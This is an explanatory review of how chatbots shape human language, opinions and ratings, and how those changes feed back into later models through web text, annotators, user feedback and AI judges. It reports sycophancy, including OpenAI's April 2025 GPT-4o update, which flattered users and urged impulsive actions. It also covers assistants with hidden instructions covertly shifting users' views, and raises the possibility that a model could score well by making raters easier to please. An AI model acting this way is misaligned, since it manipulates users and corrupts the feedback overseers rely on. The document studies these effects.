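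Yakura and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that speakers began to avoid "delve" because it had become well known as a sign of AI writing and they didn't want to sound inauthentic. The other is that OpenAI changed its models. Editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380, compared with about 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which uses the word less than human authors do.

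The timing suggests that people were avoiding "delve". ChatGPT's free version switched to GPT-4o in May 2024, and GPT-4o still heavily overused the word when people began using it less. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that its use in the abstracts of scientific preprints began to fall even earlier, in April 2024. Researchers had just published lists of words that gave away AI writing. The use of "significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising.

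Changes in the models also don't easily explain why the use of "delve" fell below the expected level. If ChatGPT had only stopped overusing the word, people's use of it should have returned to normal. GPT-5 does underuse "delve", but Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT underused did not generally become rarer in speech. People deliberately avoiding the word, however, could well end up saying it less than before.

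Avoidance doesn't explain everything, though. "Meticulous" was on one of the lists from spring 2024, but podcasters kept using it. Perhaps people outside a small group of researchers start to avoid a word only after it becomes a joke, as "delve" did.

### Opinions after writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also take up a model's opinions, which would matter more than a preference for "mug" over "cup". They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

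In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Jakesch and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that a random person from the assisted group was more favourable than a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100.

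Few people noticed the slant. Thirty percent of those who probably disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions weren't balanced, compared with 10 percent of those who agreed with it.

The people who wrote alone had seen none of the model's arguments, so reading those arguments might have been enough to change someone's mind, even without an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues also didn't ask for opinions before the task. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

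In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the information alone can't account for the whole shift.

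In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, and people who wrote alone did not.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected warnings to help, as they have in misinformation research. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after. Neither message reduced the shift. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

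In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its text, yet their opinions moved too. This is the most puzzling result, because if writing the model's arguments changes people's minds, these users' opinions should have changed little.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) suggest an answer in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, so they spent their time judging the model's ideas instead of coming up with their own. If a suggestion raised a topic, the essay was much more likely to cover it, even after Bhat and colleagues controlled for suggested text that the writers had accepted. For example, a writer might reject a sentence about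 how social media keeps families in touch, then write her own sentence about families. The writers still felt in full control because they could change anything.

It is also unclear what kind of change the surveys detected. Williams-Ceci and colleagues consider several explanations but did not design their experiments to distinguish between them. People may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just written, or they may have had no firm view and inferred one from their own essay, or the model's arguments may have been fresh in their minds. The last effect would probably wear off quickly, whereas someone who has concluded that she supports standardized testing may continue to think so.

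### Learning a bias that an AI has amplified

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the model's position. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) started instead with a small human bias and tracked how it passed to an AI and back to people.

Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. The program answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new arrays.

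The program amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct answers, with just enough of them switched to make 53 percent "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias exactly. They then trained it on random answers, of which 53 percent were "more sad", and it called every array "more sad". When the faces don't help predict the answer, a program best matches its training data by always giving the more common answer. Preference training can similarly exaggerate a majority among raters.

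A new group of 50 people then did the task with the program. For each array, they gave their own answer first, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Over the trials, they learned to see the faces as sadder. They had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before using the program, and this share rose among their first answers to 50.7 percent in the first block of trials and 61.4 percent in the last.

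When the partner was another human, the bias did not grow. Human partners were less biased than the program, and participants changed their answer in only 11 percent of disagreements with them, compared with 33 percent of disagreements with the program. Glickman and Sharot separated these two causes by misleading some participants about who their partner was. People who thought the program was a human reached 55.3 percent in the last block, and people who thought human answers came from an AI reached 54.6 percent. So both the AI's judgments and the belief that they came from an AI contributed.

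The same process can improve people's judgment. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm lowered their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to where people started, the two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more.

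Glickman and Sharot also tested a public product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and 38 percent afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. A second version of the experiment had the same result.

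In hiring experiments by other researchers, described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), participants matched a moderately biased AI system's racial preferences almost exactly. But an employer who follows a recommendation may go back to her old habits once the system is gone. The face experiment is more informative on this point, because people responded before they saw the AI's answer. They knew the AI would answer next, though, and Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to find out how long the bias lasts.

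### From a shifted answer to a changed value

In the opinion experiments, researchers told the models to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out how much influence such a system could have. In a sample they checked, 86 percent of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended view. An ordinary chatbot seldom argues one side so consistently, so the half-point shift is a poor guide to what most users experience.

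Still, ordinary products have slants of their own, such as Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers and the sycophancy of chatbots, which tend to flatter and agree with their users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found sycophancy to be common in leading public models. Sycophantic answers could make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair the relationship, which is closer to a change in values than a new opinion on fracking is. Users also trusted and preferred the models that gave these answers. This complicates training on user feedback, because the users most affected may be the ones who rate the flattery highly.

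How long an effect lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose one session moves someone's opinion by half a point, and half of any shift wears off each week. After four weeks without the tool, only about 0.03 of a point is left, and she will write and rate much as she did before. If she instead has a session every week, each adding half a point, the shift eventually levels off at one point just after a session and half a point just before the next. Regular use could therefore sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so we can't tell from their results how quickly opinions drift back or whether repeated use adds to the shift.

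A person can also change an opinion without changing their values. Someone who hears that standardized tests help poor students get noticed may start to support the tests because she already cared about fairness. If the assistant had changed her values, her answers should also shift on subjects it never mentioned, such as school fees or inheritance tax. The writing experiments mainly tracked opinions on the topic people had just written about.

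If a model did change people's values, they might find it harder to push back than they did with "delve", a word anyone can notice and decide to stop using. Most participants in the opinion experiments thought a slanted assistant was balanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant, but these participants' opinions shifted just as far as those of participants who weren't warned.

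## How changed texts and ratings reach the next model

People who pick up a chatbot's words or opinions affect a later model only if their writing or judgments get into its training data. This can happen in four main ways: developers collect web text for pretraining, pay annotators to compare answers, record how users react to a chatbot, and use AI systems to judge text. An earlier model's output can also enter the data directly at each of these points, before it has changed anyone's habits.

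### Web text

The public web is the largest source of pretraining text, and developers often get it from Common Crawl, which fetches billions of pages in each snapshot. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. In the last snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

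Programs that detect AI writing make many mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues estimated how often. Hardly any web text from before 2022 came from a language model, so they could treat a detector's hits in those snapshots as false alarms. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages. On labelled English test texts, it caught about 72.5 percent of those that AI had written. A simple correction is

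AI share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 25 percent of pages, the formula gives 20.5/68, or about 30 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors and error rates that vary by language, length and type of site. Their non-English figures are less reliable, because the detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in tests on languages other than English.

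Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, much lower than the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimated from the same archive for English-only pages a month later. Bestvater and colleagues counted flagged pages without correcting for the ones their detector missed. They also flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021, so their settings were probably stricter. They flagged more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release, but that figure covers only pages whose code includes a publication date, which Pew Research Center says make up 10 to 15 percent of each sample.

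AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service or a Swedish rabbit breeder. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6 percent in the most connected, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. They found it on about 6 percent of pages on .gov and .edu sites. The share of AI text in a training set therefore depends heavily on which sites and dates the developer chooses. If half of a training set came from before 2022 and half from August 2026, about 12 percent of its pages would contain AI text before any filtering.

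These figures cover only text generated by a model. If a blogger has picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT and now uses it in her own writing, a detector should count her post as human. The 24 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of the remaining text people would have written differently without chatbots.

Standard filters mostly don't select pages by who wrote them. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps behind FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. These steps remove adult sites, pages that don't seem to be in English, near-duplicates within a snapshot, and pages with too much repetition. They also remove pages where at least 67 percent of lines are shorter than 30 characters, or where 12 percent or fewer of lines end in punctuation. This filtering could keep a fluent AI-written page about dog-walking and remove a forum thread full of short, unpunctuated replies.

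Filters do seem to catch some repetitive AI text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) tested a similar set of filters on human and AI-written comments about videos, joined into longer documents. The filters kept more of the text from humans, and from a mixture of models told to cover different themes, than from a single model. The test was a small stand-in for real pretraining, but it suggests that developers can't rely on ordinary filters to remove AI text that is varied enough.

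Many developers deliberately add AI-generated text to their training data. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model A.X K2 was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens that include synthetic data, some of it from stronger open models. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that mixing equal parts synthetic and ordinary web text improved performance.

### Paid annotators

Annotators who compare answers supply far less data than the web does, but their choices directly affect what a model learns to favour. An earlier model can influence those choices if an annotator consults it while working or has come to share its standards. Researchers have mostly looked for annotators who consult a model while working.

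Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers to write free-text answers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often, so others may have missed it. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using a model for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

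We can't assume the same rates for preference data. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so annotators have less reason to ask a chatbot. Those who do would be harder to catch, because the researchers in the survey mostly recognised AI use by writing style or by how fast a worker finished, and a choice between two answers has no writing style. When the researchers found AI-written answers, 57 percent excluded them, while 14 percent kept at least some without special treatment.

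Some developers let annotators consult chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data for a set of reward models, where annotators could use search engines and leading chatbots from several companies under strict guidelines. This makes sense for checking a date or a line of code. The project also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs where an annotator couldn't tell which answer people should prefer. That removes noise, but probably also some questions on which people really disagree.

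Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's suggestions first affects annotators' labels. They recruited 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, many about COVID vaccination. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Among annotators who didn't see GPT-4's proposed labels, majorities chose 40 percent of them. Among those who did, the figure was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the proposals.

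The suggestions also changed the findings. Unassisted annotators identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 of 200 quotes, and assisted annotators in 19. The assisted group was no faster, but its members felt more confident and agreed with each other more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose was 8 percent without help and 38 percent when the screen had already highlighted them. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, but here it came partly from everyone seeing the same suggestion.

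Participants labelled items, which differs from judging which answer is better, and the suggestions were on the screen while they worked. So the experiment doesn't show that people who used a chatbot last month rate differently today.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Companies also learn from the people who use their chatbots. They can record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or whether someone keeps using the product. These users may have spent months with earlier versions, so they could well judge a new one by habits they formed using the old ones.

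The best-documented case of such feedback going wrong is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After pretraining, OpenAI trains a model on example answers by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

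OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It gave no figures for the weights, but made-up numbers show how a small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one get these scores:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total without thumbs | Total with 20% weight on thumbs |
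|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The primary signal still favours the frank answer, but training would now make the flattering one more likely.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The results were good, though a test based on what users like is poorly suited to finding a fault caused by pleasing them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

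The episode shows that users' reactions can change a widely used model, and that a company can misjudge the result even with several checks in place. It is much weaker evidence of cultural change. People enjoyed flattery long before ChatGPT, so the update could have exploited a taste that no chatbot had created. OpenAI noticed that far more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. This change in use made sycophancy more dangerous, but it doesn't show that people's standards for a good answer had changed.

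In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, though it would help less if months of flattery had changed what satisfied them.

### AI judges

Developers also use AI systems as raters because they are cheap and fast. *TaP* (2025) compared human and AI judgments of 300 pairs of answers. Human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time, and AI judges did so more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement between humans and AI judges ranged from just under 80 percent to 90 percent. *TaP* cites this as evidence that AI judges reliably reflect human preferences.

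Ratings from AI judges may reflect little besides the majority's preferences. Suppose people split 70–30 on every pair they compare. Two people picked at random then agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An AI judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time and with another such judge every time. It therefore looks more reliable than a human, but its ratings would omit the preferences of the other 30 percent.

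AI judgments also help decide which web pages go into a model's pretraining data, even when people wrote every page. Developers made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, by having Llama 3 score pages for educational value and training a filter on the scores. *GneissWeb* reports that a strict cut-off kept 1.3 trillion tokens and a looser one 5.4 trillion. Llama 3's developers had used a filter trained on scores from Llama 2 to help choose Llama 3's own training data, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025).

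Another popular filter, from the DCLM project, was trained to pick out text that resembled AI-written instructions or popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". *Gaperon* (2025) hid questions from standard AI tests among web pages and found that this filter ranked them very highly. Keeping only the top 5 percent of pages would raise the share of such questions about twentyfold. The experiment concerned leaked test questions, but a filter trained on AI-written examples might also rank highly ordinary pages that read like a chatbot's explanations, including pages by people who have learned to write that way.

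### Raters as an independent source

Standard RLHF treats human ratings as measurements of something outside the training process. It assumes that the model and its predecessors haven't influenced the raters' judgments and that the raters' standards don't change over time.

Raters' standards can change independently of the model, for example if fashion turns against sweet cakes for reasons unrelated to AI. But if an annotator copies a chatbot's verdict to finish sooner, her rating is no longer independent, even though her own taste may not have changed.

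The most important case for machine culture is one where both fail. Suppose raters in 2022 split evenly between a sponge recipe with vanilla and the same recipe without it. After four years of chatbot recipes, 60 percent choose the one with vanilla. By the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model trained on the new ratings will score the vanilla recipe about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), even though neither recipe has changed. Someone who has only the later ratings can't tell that an earlier model helped produce the difference.

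This may be fine, because the raters do like vanilla now, and a chatbot that ignored their preference would serve them badly. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the ratings to check whether the earlier model was right to recommend vanilla so often, because that model influenced the raters.

Yakura and colleagues make a similar argument about text. They conclude from podcasters' adoption of words typical of ChatGPT that human language is no longer an "independent external anchor" and that people and machines now form one system. This challenges researchers' earlier expectation that fresh human language would partly contain model collapse because models couldn't change it.

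They also simulated how a word spreads through a network of speakers, one of whom never stops using it. The word spread much further when that speaker had many connections, as a chatbot does, than when the speaker was an ordinary member of the network. It also reached speakers who never had contact with the highly connected one.

Yakura and colleagues are right that human language is no longer strictly independent of models, since even a small influence ends independence. But the shift so far may be small. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, only 13 clearly became more common in science and technology podcasts, and "delve" later fell below its expected level. New human text could still correct most of a model's peculiarities while passing a few of them on to later models.

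### Alignment collapse

A training loop can go wrong even if raters are independent and never change their minds. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers. Retraining should let raters correct the reward model's mistakes, but the language model's answers also determine which comparisons the reward model learns from.

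Let θ stand for the language model's internal numbers and φ for the reward model's. J is the usual training goal, the average reward minus the KL penalty. Once retraining has finished, the reward model depends on the answers it trained on, so its numbers can be written φ*(θ). The full effect of a small change in the language model on J is then

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the gain with the reward model held fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, is the gain or loss from changing what the reward model will learn. Standard iterative RLHF leaves out the second term, treating the reward model as fixed in each round of training even though the answers from that round will later change it.

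If the reward model overrates long recipes, the language model starts writing them because they score well. The next round of comparisons then consists largely of long recipes, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on such data can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. Over many rounds, the scores stay high while the answers get worse, which they call alignment collapse. In their small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A larger reward model could substantially improve the results of standard training.

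Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts an approximation of the missing term back. For a reward model that scores answers one at a time, it amounts to

adjusted score = r − k × (r − u)

where r is the reward model's score, u is the score that people's real preferences would give, and k is a positive number. k is larger when the developer makes the correction stronger or when retraining can easily move the score. Suppose a long recipe scores 8 but deserves 5, and a short one scores 6 but deserves 7. With k at 0.8, the long recipe drops to 5.6 and the short one rises to 6.8, so training now favours the better recipe.

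A developer who knew u wouldn't need a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the last two versions of the reward model. The method moves each answer's score further in the direction that retraining just moved it. For example, if retraining lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, so the method lowers the score further.

They tested both versions on a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, over 500 rounds. Another AI model then compared the answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The version with access to the correct preferences beat standard training on 440 questions, lost on 256 and tied on the rest. The practical version, which had to estimate those preferences, had a much smaller advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

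Human tastes don't change in this work. In the theory, people have a fixed probability of preferring one answer to another, and in the language-model test, a frozen copy of Llama stood in for the raters. Alignment collapse is therefore a growing gap between the reward model and a fixed standard. If chatbots changed what people wanted, the preferences passed on to later models would shift even if the reward model matched its raters perfectly.

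The remedy also relies on the raters' standard staying fixed. Looking ahead helps because the raters will eventually mark down an answer that the reward model overrates. If answers could change the raters' standard, a language model trained to look ahead might score well by making people easier to please.

### From changed raters to a changed model

There is evidence that chatbots can change people's word choices and opinions, and ratings certainly change models. The idea that chatbots have changed people in ways that altered the ratings used to train a later model is an inference from these two points. None of the studies cited here traces a single shift from a model, through people, into a later model's preference data.

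Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots with different habits and, after a few weeks, having them compare answers with no chatbot present. They could then train a separate reward model on each group's choices, use each reward model to train a language model, and check whether the two language models differed in the same way as the original chatbots.

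The experiment by Yakura and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. Minutes after talking to a chatbot, people preferred its word over a synonym 63 percent of the time. Suppose raters showed the same preference when comparing answers that differed only in that word, and the model was equally likely to use either word before training. The RLHF formula with β at 0.25 would then make the next model use the chatbot's word 89 percent of the time. If only one rater in ten had just talked to the chatbot and the rest had no preference, raters would choose its word 51.3 percent of the time, and the next model would use it about 55 percent of the time. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how many raters a model has reached and how long their preference lasts, and nobody has measured either for the people whose ratings train today's models.

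## Mathematical models of preferences and models that shape each other

That estimate follows a preference through one round of training. Over many rounds, a small shift could fade, level off or keep growing, and it is hard to tell which without calculating it. Researchers have therefore used simple mathematical rules for how people choose, how models learn and how tastes change to work out what happens over time.

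### A fixed standard and a moving one

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Every learner starts with a prior, the probability she gives each possible language before she hears anything. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on what she hears, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner.

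Suppose bakers hold one of two views, that a sponge should contain vanilla or that it should not, and follow their own view nine times in ten. Each newcomer sees one cake, and beforehand gives the vanilla view a probability of 60 percent. If the cake contains vanilla, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93

A plain cake lowers it to 0.14. If a chain starts with a baker who is against vanilla, the chance that a newcomer holds the vanilla view is 22 percent in the first generation, 36 percent in the second, 54 percent in the fifth and 59 percent in the tenth. It levels off at 60 percent, which is the prior. A chain that starts with a vanilla baker falls to the same 60 percent.

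Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens for any set of languages and any amount of data, provided that learners share a prior and never get permanently stuck on one language. The first baker's cake is a single piece of evidence, and its influence weakens with each generation, whereas the prior affects every learner. The prior covers everything that makes an idea easy or hard to pick up, including what people have learned elsewhere, so it need not be inborn.

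The result changes if learners always adopt the likelier view. In the example, each newcomer would adopt the view her one cake supports, and the two views would end up equally common whatever the prior. But if bakers followed their views only 55 percent of the time, one cake would be too weak as evidence to outweigh the prior, so every newcomer would adopt the vanilla view. A mild leaning can disappear or become universal, depending on how much information passes between generations.

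Kalish (2007) confirmed the general prediction in chains of people learning mathematical functions. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which adults passed on an invented language. Each learner had only a weak bias against unpredictable variation, yet the chains gradually eliminated the variation. When learners in a chain have different biases, the stronger ones prevail, according to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*. If that also holds for chains that mix people and chatbots, the result would depend on whose biases are stronger.

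In all these chains, the learners' bias stays fixed. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* described a way for the bias itself to change. The process starts with indirect bias, which the tutorial *Model 4* defines as copying certain people more than others, such as the successful or the old, instead of judging each trait by itself.

Suppose apprentices pick the baker with the most elaborate icing. They learn from her to make elaborate icing and to admire it. The next apprentices grow up among people who admire it more, so they look for a teacher whose icing is even more elaborate. The trait and the preference for it reinforce each other, even if the cakes taste no better. Boyd and Richerson called this a runaway process.

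Most mathematical models of AI training assume that people's preferences are fixed, but a recent one lets them change. The simplest models leave out human choice.

### Training with nobody choosing

When developers train a model on an earlier model's output, rare content can disappear through random drift alone. Suppose a model writes 100 sponge recipes, each with a 2 percent chance of using oil, and these become the next model's entire training set. The chance that none of them uses oil is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If that happens, neither the next model nor any model after it can learn about oil sponges from its training set. If each model writes its 100 recipes with probabilities that exactly match the proportions in its training set, the chance that two randomly picked recipes differ falls by an average of 1 percent a round, to 37 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds.

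Researchers disagree about when model collapse would occur. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reviews the dispute. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output can make rare content disappear permanently. Alemohammad and colleagues found that quality and diversity declined without enough fresh real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that developers can mitigate collapse by keeping the real data and adding model output to it.

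These findings rest on different assumptions about whether old data is kept, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the developer in the example adds each new batch to the original recipes, the oil recipes stay in the training set, and a later model can still learn from them. Developers keep old web text, so a loop that discards all earlier data each round represents pretraining poorly.

Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that training stays stable when less than a third of the data is synthetic. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended the proof to larger shares of synthetic data. Their proof requires that the best model the developer could train closely matches the real data and that training starts near that model. It allows more synthetic data when the match is closer.

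### Users with fixed preferences

The image service Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, and the user can choose to enlarge a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only pictures that users enlarged. A developer who trains on it therefore trains on model output that people have selected.

Ferbach and colleagues turned this into a model. A user sees K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward, or how much users like the candidate. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry rule. The developer then trains the next model only on the picks. When K is very large, each item's share changes as follows:

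new share = old share × e^r / (average of e^r over the model's output)

This is the RLHF formula with β equal to 1, and t rounds of it give the same result as RLHF with β equal to 1/t. The sponge table from earlier therefore also shows how this loop progresses. Creamed butter starts at 50 percent and reaches 66.2 percent after one round and 91.9 percent after four. It rises because the same mild preference is applied in every round, without a reward model or any change in people's tastes.

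Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of e^r / largest e^r

In the sponge example with a very large K, the formula guarantees a rise of at least 0.18 in the first round, and the actual rise is 0.24, from 2.05 to 2.29. The average climbs fastest when users like some items much more than others. But each round removes some of the less-liked items, so these differences shrink. In the long run the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

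More than one item can survive. If users like two methods equally, and better than all the rest, both remain in the same proportion to each other as at the start. The loop removes the options users like less, so the only differences left are ones they don't care about.

Ferbach and colleagues tried this with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Instead of users, they used a classifier, a program that recognises what a picture shows. When they used it to reward pictures for looking like airplanes, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

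In a second run, the classifier rewarded any picture it could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than about others. Human raters who prefer clear answers could similarly make some subjects rarer, even if they have nothing against those subjects.

Ferbach and colleagues then added reference data, which is training data from a fixed source outside the loop. When two thirds of each training set were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only if the pictures users pick make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of pictures they choose among. With four pictures, that is less than a quarter. Wei and Zhang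 (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add that real data is not enough protection if some of the people choosing work against what users want.

### When preferences follow the model

If people's preferences stay fixed, the loop at least gives them more of what they originally wanted. The work on alignment collapse assumed fixed preferences, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption.

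They describe each kind of output by its features, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The users share one preference, a list of the same kind with length at most 1. To get an output's reward, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so outputs whose features match the preference score highest. Every round has three steps:

1. Choice: users see K candidates and pick one with probability proportional to e^(τ × reward). The number τ is the sharpness of choice, and a higher τ means that users pick the best candidate more reliably.
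2. Retraining: new share = (1 − η) × share in the reference data + η × share among the picks. Here η is the synthetic part of the training set.
3. Drift: new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features of the new model's output. The drift rate β sets how quickly users come to like what they see.

Suppose a model suggests vanilla sponge 55 percent of the time and almond sponge 45 percent. Vanilla has the features (1, 0) and almond (0, 1), so they have nothing in common. Users start with the preference (0.1, 0), a slight liking for vanilla and none for almond. The sharpness is 1, the drift rate is 0.1, K is very large and there is no reference data. Vanilla's share among the picks, and so in the next model, is

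0.55 × e^0.1 / (0.55 × e^0.1 + 0.45) = 0.575

The users' preference then moves to

0.9 × (0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.575, 0.425) = (0.147, 0.043)

They now like both sponges more, but vanilla has gained slightly more than almond, and the gap between the two has grown from 0.1 to about 0.105. In the next round vanilla reaches 0.600. With 90 percent reference data, split evenly between the two sponges, the first step instead gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.575, or 0.507. Continuing the calculation gives these shares for vanilla:

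| Round | Fixed preference, no reference data | Drifting preference, no reference data | Drifting preference, 90% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.0% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 76.9% | 87.8% | 50.1% |

Drift has little effect at first but a considerable one by the tenth round, and it can also change which option wins. If almond starts at 55 percent and users initially prefer vanilla by only 0.01, vanilla would slowly overtake almond and eventually replace it if preferences stayed fixed. With drift, one round of seeing mostly almond cancels that preference, and almond then gains until vanilla is gone. Users get less and less of what they first preferred, but they are content with the result by the end.

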